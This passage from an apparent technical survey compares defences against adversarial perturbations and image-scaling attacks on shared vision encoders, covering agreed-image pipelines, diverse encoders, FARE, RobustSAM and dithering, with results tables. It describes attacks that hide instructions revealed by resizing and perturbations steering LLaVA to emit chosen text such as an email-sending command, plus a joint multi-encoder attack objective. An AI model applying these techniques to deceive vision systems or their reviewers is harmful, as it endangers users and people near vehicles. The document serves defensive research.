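The website can avoid these differences by preparing the picture once. It decodes the file, fills in transparent areas, shrinks the picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with a safe algorithm, and sends the result to the filter, the model and the human reviewer. No later stage should open the original file, because another decoder or resizer might produce a different picture.

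Google already did part of this in 2020. Narayan and colleagues found that it re-encoded images uploaded to its website service or sent to Gmail, but not video or audio. Their test video reached the browser unmodified and triggered an old flaw they had restored in Firefox and Chrome for the experiment. Re-encoding gives all recipients the same new file, but their programs may still resize it differently.

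The filter in the example accepts only 224 pixels, so shrinking the agreed picture again to fit it would lose the small letters. Shrinking everyone's copy to 224 would restore agreement, but the model would lose detail it needs. The filter could instead examine the agreed picture in 25 overlapping tiles, but this takes 25 passes and may miss objects that span several tiles. A filter that accepts 1,024 pixels would be simpler. The reviewer's screen must also show the picture at full size, since a thumbnail is another resized copy.

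The system must also identify each image correctly. vLLM lets callers choose an identifier for an image so that the server can reuse earlier work. According to vLLM, if two callers use the same identifier for different images, the server may use the first image for both. A filter could then approve one image while the model answers questions about another. By default, vLLM identifies images by a hash of their content, which avoids this problem.

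### One agreed image or several resizers

Using one agreed image still leaves a single point of failure, because a false picture from the shared resizer reaches every task and the reviewer.

Keeping one agreed image still helps with uploads when the shared resizer reveals a hidden instruction while shrinking a picture, because the instruction also appears in the copies that the reviewer and the filter check. What the original showed hardly matters if nobody uses it. An agreed image doesn't help against adversarial perturbations, which a person can't see in that image either.

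A car's camera images have to match the real road, so an image from which a pedestrian has disappeared is wrong even if all the tasks agree on it. Separate resizers can help here because an attacker has to find changes that work on all of them, and a program can compare the resized copies. ScaleGuard uses such a comparison to look for hidden text.

Each additional resizer or decoder is also more code to secure. If, for illustration, each decoder had a 10 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one of three independent decoders had one would be 27 percent. If all three run in the main process, an attacker needs to exploit only the weakest. Comparing their outputs therefore works best when each decoder has its own sandbox, because an attacker who takes over one can then falsify only that copy of the image, which will no longer match the others.

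The comparison also needs a tolerance, because copies of different sizes never match exactly, and a small local change may fall within that tolerance. The system must also be able to act on a mismatch. A website can reject the file. A car on the road doesn't have that option, but it can slow down or rely more on another sensor.

No published experiment appears to have compared the two designs, so the choice depends on what the system has to get right. One agreed image suits content moderation and AI assistants that act with a user's approval, because a check is useful only if it covers the image the model receives. Separate resizers make more sense in a vehicle whose tasks already need different resolutions, though a second camera with its own processing would also catch faults that occur before resizing. Separate resizers also suit a company scanning a training collection for hidden content,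 which can run several overnight on an isolated machine and have a person look at any image whose copies don't match.

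## Separate, diverse or hardened encoders

Isolated decoders and an agreed image protect the stages before the encoder. They don't help when the image is processed correctly but contains a perturbation that makes the encoder produce misleading features. To defend against this, developers can give each task its own encoder, compare the answers from dissimilar encoders, or make the shared encoder harder to fool.

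### One encoder per task

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot uses one encoder for classification, detection and segmentation. An attacker's perturbation corrupts the features with probability 0.9, and corrupted features make all three tasks fail. The developer then gives detection and segmentation encoders of their own. The perturbation, still computed on the classifier's encoder, transfers to each of the other two with probability 0.2, independently. All three tasks now fail with probability

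$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.036$$

instead of 0.9. The average number of failed tasks per attack drops from 2.7 to 1.3.

However, the probability that at least one task fails rises slightly, from 0.9 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.936, so a robot that needs all three answers to move safely is a little worse off. The attacker can also target the weakest of the three encoders, and each additional public encoder is another download that may contain a backdoor.

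The figure of 0.036 also assumes that the encoders fail independently, which is optimistic because a picture that is easy to attack on one encoder is probably easy to attack on others. If a perturbation that reaches the second encoder also reaches the third with probability 0.6, all three tasks fail with probability 0.108, three times as often.

A bigger problem is that the 0.2 describes an attacker who ignores the other two encoders. One who knows all three can include them in the calculation:

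$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{3} \cos\big(f_i(x')-\mu_i,\ f_i(x)-\mu_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{PSNR}(x,x') \ge 40\ \text{dB}$$

This is the task-agnostic attack from the section on public encoders, summed over three encoders $f_i$ with average features $\mu_i$. If it succeeds independently on each encoder with probability 0.8, all three tasks fail with probability 0.512.

Separation still helps a little here, because the attacker has to split one perturbation budget among three encoders. If the best directions for the three encoders are perpendicular and equally effective, a small perturbation split evenly between them has 1/√3, or 58 percent, of its full effect on each. This is equivalent to making the perturbation 4.8 decibels weaker, so a joint attack at 40 decibels would do roughly what a separate attack does at 45. Even that is harmful. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked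 PaliGemma's encoder at 45 decibels, accuracy on questions with numerical answers fell from 72.5 to 50.6 percent.

Separate systems don't protect against these attacks if they contain copies of the same encoder. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested two vision-language models, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which have different language models but use the same frozen CLIP encoder. Pictures computed to fool OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's caption score (CIDEr) from 115.5 to 25.5, and pictures computed to fool LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. Separate encoders also don't help against a scaling attack if they all use the same resizer.

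Separate encoders add parameters and computation. Belousov and colleagues list 21, 86 and 300 million parameters for three sizes of DINOv2, so three separate encoders of the largest size would have 900 million in total. In the driving system from the opening section, the shared backbone took 293 of about 440 milliseconds per frame. Running three such backbones one after another would raise the total to about 1,026 milliseconds. Running them in parallel would save time but require more hardware.

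### Different encoders that check each other

With one encoder per task, each answer still depends on a single encoder. A cross-check requires two answers to the same question, such as those from two pedestrian detectors built on different encoders. The system treats a disagreement as a warning, so an attacker has to fool both detectors in the same way to avoid triggering it.

How much this helps depends on how often perturbations transfer, and the measurements vary widely. In the test at 32 decibels by Pulfer and colleagues, attacks computed on the encoder iBOT left three other encoders with these accuracies:

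| Encoder | No attack | PGD | Structure invariant attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN | 85.8% | 75.1% | 17.9% |
| MAE | 71.5% | 49.5% | 13.5% |
| DINOv2 | 90.5% | 85.5% | 39.2% |

If errors on the four encoders were independent, PGD would make all four wrong on about 2 percent of the pictures, and the structure invariant attack would do so on about 43 percent. Because the encoders are the same in both cases, a low transfer rate measured with an ordinary attack is poor evidence that a set of encoders is diverse enough.

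Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) studied detectors that use frozen encoders to identify AI-generated images. Attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin, a different kind of vision transformer, about 56 percent of the time. The paper suggests that similar training goals may explain this. DINOv2 resisted attacks computed on the other two, but attacks computed on DINOv2 succeeded 31 percent of the time on CLIP and 28 percent on Swin. Anyone who pairs DINOv2 with CLIP should therefore measure transfer in both directions, because the attacker will choose the better one.

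Using different versions of CLIP is a weak form of diversity. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents a perturbation method that outperformed earlier attacks on all nine CLIP encoders tested, both in zero-shot classification and in matching pictures with text.

Attackers have also optimised against several encoders at once. *ADVEDM* (2025) computed perturbations on three versions of CLIP and one SigLIP encoder together, then tried them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The success rates of its two methods were about 20 and 30 percent lower than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target. The perturbation budget of 16 steps out of 255 was large, and these are older models. But if a joint perturbation can work on encoders the attacker has never seen, making one work on the encoders used to compute it should be easier.

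A cross-check also causes false alarms. MSN gave wrong answers for 14.2 percent of the unattacked pictures in the table, and DINOv2 for 9.5 percent. They must disagree on at least 4.7 percent of these pictures, the difference between their error rates, and could disagree on as many as 23.7 percent, their sum.

A second sensor provides more independence than a second encoder does. A laser scanner, for example, measures distances itself, so altered camera pixels can't change its readings. To keep that independence, the system has to detect objects from the laser data alone. If a network merges camera and laser features before it detects objects, the merged features are a new shared stage, and corrupted camera features may spoil them even when the laser data are correct. An attacker could also try to build an object whose colours mislead the camera and whose shape misleads the scanner. Some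 things can't be checked with a scanner at all, such as the colour of a traffic light. None of the transfer studies above included a second sensor, so their rates don't apply to this design.

### Adversarial training of the shared encoder

If the developer keeps one encoder and makes it more robust, every task that uses it can benefit. The usual method is adversarial training. For each training picture, the program runs an attack to find a harmful perturbation within a set size limit, then adjusts the network's weights so that the network handles the attacked picture correctly. Because the weights keep changing, the program has to compute new attacks throughout training.

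An encoder shared by many tasks has no single correct answer to train towards. An earlier method for CLIP, called TeCoA, used the class names of ImageNet as training targets. Schlarmann and colleagues explain that this harms other tasks because the training doesn't account for categories outside ImageNet and constrains only the direction of the features. Their length can change arbitrarily, even though vision-language models use it too.

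Their own method, FARE, instead uses the original encoder's features as the goal:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x_i+\delta_i)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the published encoder, $\phi$ is the copy being trained and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of picture $x_i$. The inner maximum is the attack, which moves the features as far as possible from the original ones, and the outer minimum trains $\phi$ to bring them back. Since an unchanged picture is also within the budget, $\phi$ learns to keep the features of clean pictures nearly the same, so existing heads and language models can use it without retraining.

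The researchers prove a limit on the remaining error for zero-shot classification. The similarity between a picture and any text changes by at most twice the distance between the old and new features, divided by the length of the old features. For example, if the old features have length 10 and the new ones are 0.5 away, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

The training needed no labels and only two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per picture. This took about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP. These are the results with a cap of 4 steps out of 255, both in training and in the attack:

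| Task | Score | Original CLIP, clean | Original CLIP, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning with LLaVA | CIDEr | 115.5 | 3.1 | 102.4 | 40.9 |
| General questions with LLaVA | accuracy | 74.5% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| Questions about text in pictures with LLaVA | accuracy | 37.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| Zero-shot classification, 13 datasets | accuracy | 73.1% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

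This test is demanding because the researchers computed the attacks on the hardened encoder with full knowledge of it. For captions and questions, they attacked the whole vision-language model. One repair helped several tasks, but their scores under attack were still less than half the original encoder's clean scores.

The encoder also became worse at some tasks even when it was not under attack. Its accuracy on satellite pictures fell from 62.6 to 18.3 percent, a drop that is not visible in the average over 13 datasets. Training with a cap of 2 steps instead of 4 gave a higher caption score without an attack (109.9) but a lower one under attack (31.0). A developer who shares the encoder across tasks has to choose one setting for all of them.

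FARE did better against attackers who want a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen texts, including a command to send an email, using 25 pictures for each text. With the original CLIP, they succeeded every time. With the encoder trained at 4 steps, none of the 150 attempts succeeded, even after 10,000 iterations each. They conclude that such attacks are no longer possible, which is too strong, because zero successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent, and a better attack may exist.

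The study didn't test detection, segmentation or depth estimation, the tasks that matter most to a robot or car.

### Later work on FARE

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied FARE to DINO and DINOv2, so the method isn't limited to encoders trained with text. The hardened encoders also predicted which pictures look alike to people better than the originals did, even without an attack, so hardening doesn't lower every clean score.

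Other successors change what the encoder learns from. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP on attacked web pictures paired with their original texts. In a preliminary test with a medium-sized CLIP, accuracy over 14 datasets averaged 56.07 percent on clean pictures and 33.62 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses varied descriptions instead of one fixed phrase per class. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA with FARE. The first two methods were tested against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 1 step out of 255, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table above.

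CLIP also has a text encoder, which FARE leaves unprotected. An attacker may alter the text instead of the image, so *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) hardens the text encoder as well.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares FARE with several other hardened encoders inside vision-language models. Some of the AdvXL encoders scored higher than FARE under most of the attacks, so FARE is no longer the best available choice.

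One recent result suggests that a single repair may not serve every task. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applied FARE to the encoders of *world models*, networks that predict how a scene will change. Contrary to the original FARE study, it found that training on pictures from the task itself was important and that a general collection such as ImageNet wasn't enough. If each task needs its own training pictures, a developer must either collect pictures for all of them or harden a separate encoder for each.

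### Hardening with a few trained numbers

Some developers can't afford to retrain a large encoder, or don't want to risk changing it. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) leaves all the encoder's weights unchanged. It adds ten tokens that don't depend on the picture to those that represent the picture's patches. Training on 1,600 pictures adjusts only these ten tokens, so that the features of both clean and attacked pictures stay close to those the original encoder produces for the clean pictures.

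The extra tokens raised the largest DINOv2's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 0.3 to 63.1 percent, and its segmentation score on attacked ADE20k images from 4.7 to 23.3 mIoU. Scores on clean images barely changed and were 85.6 percent and 47.2 mIoU with the tokens.

These results look better than FARE's, but the test was much easier. The researchers call the attacks white-box but computed them on DINOv2 without the tokens, which they assume the developer keeps secret. The high scores may therefore only show that the attacks were not optimized for the encoder with the tokens. The researchers concede that an attacker could quickly train similar tokens and perhaps use them to build a better attack.

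Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, modify the Segment Anything Model by training 512 numbers out of about 94 million. They work on the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's encoder and split each table of weights into three parts:

$$W = U P V^{T}$$

$U$ and $V$ contain patterns that the layer responds to or produces, and $P$ contains one number for the strength of each pattern. RobustSAM keeps the patterns fixed and trains only the strengths, using attacked images and their correct masks from Pascal VOC.

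Long and colleagues found that attacks made for one kind of prompt, a point or a box, often fail on the other, so they designed an attack on features that both depend on. With a cap of 16 steps, the results were:

| Dataset | Attacked, original SAM | Attacked, RobustSAM | Clean with box, original SAM | Clean with box, RobustSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 6.4 | 35.0 | 87.1 | 80.9 |
| COCO | 5.9 | 29.6 | 78.8 | 64.2 |
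| SA-1B | 8.1 | 36.0 | 94.0 | 74.0 |

All values are mIoU. The paper emphasises how well RobustSAM preserves the original performance. RobustSAM does this better than the other adaptation methods compared, but it still lost 20 points on SA-1B, SAM's training dataset. Clean scores with point prompts rose on VOC and COCO, perhaps because the training taught the model which object a point usually indicates in such pictures.

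Long and colleagues don't describe recomputing any attack against RobustSAM, so its scores could be much lower against an informed attacker. It's also unclear whether RobustSAM helps other tasks that use SAM's encoder. RobustSAM is trained to produce correct masks, whereas FARE is trained to keep features unchanged, so a head trained on SAM's original features may no longer work with RobustSAM's.

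### Dithering the picture before the encoder

The defence by Belousov and colleagues alters every picture before the encoder receives it, as the RAW-based camera filter does, and leaves the encoder unchanged. It uses *Floyd–Steinberg dithering*, an old technique for printing photographs with few colours.

The program goes through the picture pixel by pixel and rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With three levels, these are about 0, 128 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 128, which is 28 too high, so the program subtracts a total of 28 from neighbouring pixels that it hasn't rounded yet. The average brightness of the area stays about the same, but the attacker's exact values are gone. A blur then smooths out the dots.

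The researchers tested six tasks, four with the smallest DINOv2 and two with PaliGemma. They used the structure invariant attack with a cap of 3 steps. The table shows scores with three levels and blurring, and the last column gives the worst result against an attacker who knew about the dithering.

| Task | Score | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Dithering, clean | Dithering, attacked | Dithering, informed attacker |
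|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | accuracy | 94.9% | 0.4% | 90.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Segmentation | mIoU | 79.3 | 21.3 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 63.2 |
| Depth estimation | error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 4.11 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Retrieval | mAP | 84.5 | 0.6 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Captioning | SPICE | 24.9 | 5.8 | 18.7 | 16.6 | not tested |
| Open-ended questions | accuracy | 77.1% | 32.7% | 66.9% | 61.7% | not tested |

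SPICE measures whether a caption mentions the right objects and relations. Combining dithering with blurring raised the scores under attack in all six tasks. Blurring accounts for part of this improvement, since blurring alone protected retrieval better than the combination did and left classification accuracy at 69.7 percent.

The informed attack may have been weak. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack rounded the picture when running the model but ignored the rounding when calculating the gradient. The researchers tried five different numbers of rounding levels, and rounded either in every iteration or in about half of them. When the attack rounded in every iteration, even the undefended model classified 91.6 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.4 percent under the ordinary attack. An attack that used the defence's own three levels also did less damage than one with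 12, though matching the defence should help. Both results suggest that the attack's search was working badly. The description also doesn't mention the blur as part of the attacker's calculation, although a blur has an exact gradient and would be easy to include. The 77.3 percent figure is therefore an optimistic estimate of accuracy against a determined attacker.

Larger encoders tolerated dithering better. In retrieval with three levels and no blur, the smallest DINOv2 scored 72.0 mAP under attack, while the version with 300 million parameters scored 88.9, the same as it did without attack or defence. A developer with enough computing power for several small encoders might therefore do better with one large encoder behind this filter, though only the smallest version was tested against informed attacks.

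A popular alternative is *diffusion denoising*, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating network to remove both the noise and the perturbation. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested this with DINOv2 and found that enough noise to stop an attack also reduced performance on the tasks, regardless of encoder size. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture, and the segmentation mask was empty. In the comparison by Belousov and colleagues, strong denoising lowered segmentation on clean images from 79.3 to 61.3 mIoU, a much larger drop than dithering caused.

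### Combining and comparing the three answers

A hardened encoder is still shared, so an attack that defeats it may defeat every task that uses it. Developers can reduce this risk by cross-checking several hardened encoders against each other. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) tested a strong transfer attack on models with various defences. The attack succeeded in only 17.04 percent of cases on average, with a cap of 16 steps. The researchers chose that large cap because smaller ones left too few successes to compare. But the attackers didn't know the defended models, and a joint attack on several hardened encoders would be a harder test.

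| Answer | What it stops | What it costs | How well it has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder per task | many attacks computed on one encoder from reaching the other tasks; much less effective against a joint attack | an extra encoder to store, run and check for backdoors for each task | studies measured transfer between encoders, but didn't count how often separate tasks failed on the same picture |
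| Different encoders or sensors with a cross-check | attacks that fool only one of them, if the system can act on a warning | a second answer to the same question, and false alarms | transfer rates range from very low to above 50 percent; the case for a second sensor rests on argument here |
| Hardened encoder: FARE | most of the damage from chosen sentences, and part of the damage from other small perturbations | brief extra training and lower scores on many clean pictures | attacks recomputed on the hardened encoder, for captioning, questions and classification |
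| Hardened encoder: extra tokens or RobustSAM | part of the damage from attacks made for the original encoder | little training; almost no clean loss with the tokens, up to 20 points with RobustSAM | no attack recomputed on the hardened version; RobustSAM tested only on segmentation |
| Dithering before the encoder | much of the damage from small perturbations in six tasks | no training, but lower clean scores, especially for captions | informed attacker tried on four of the six tasks, with an attack that may have been weak |
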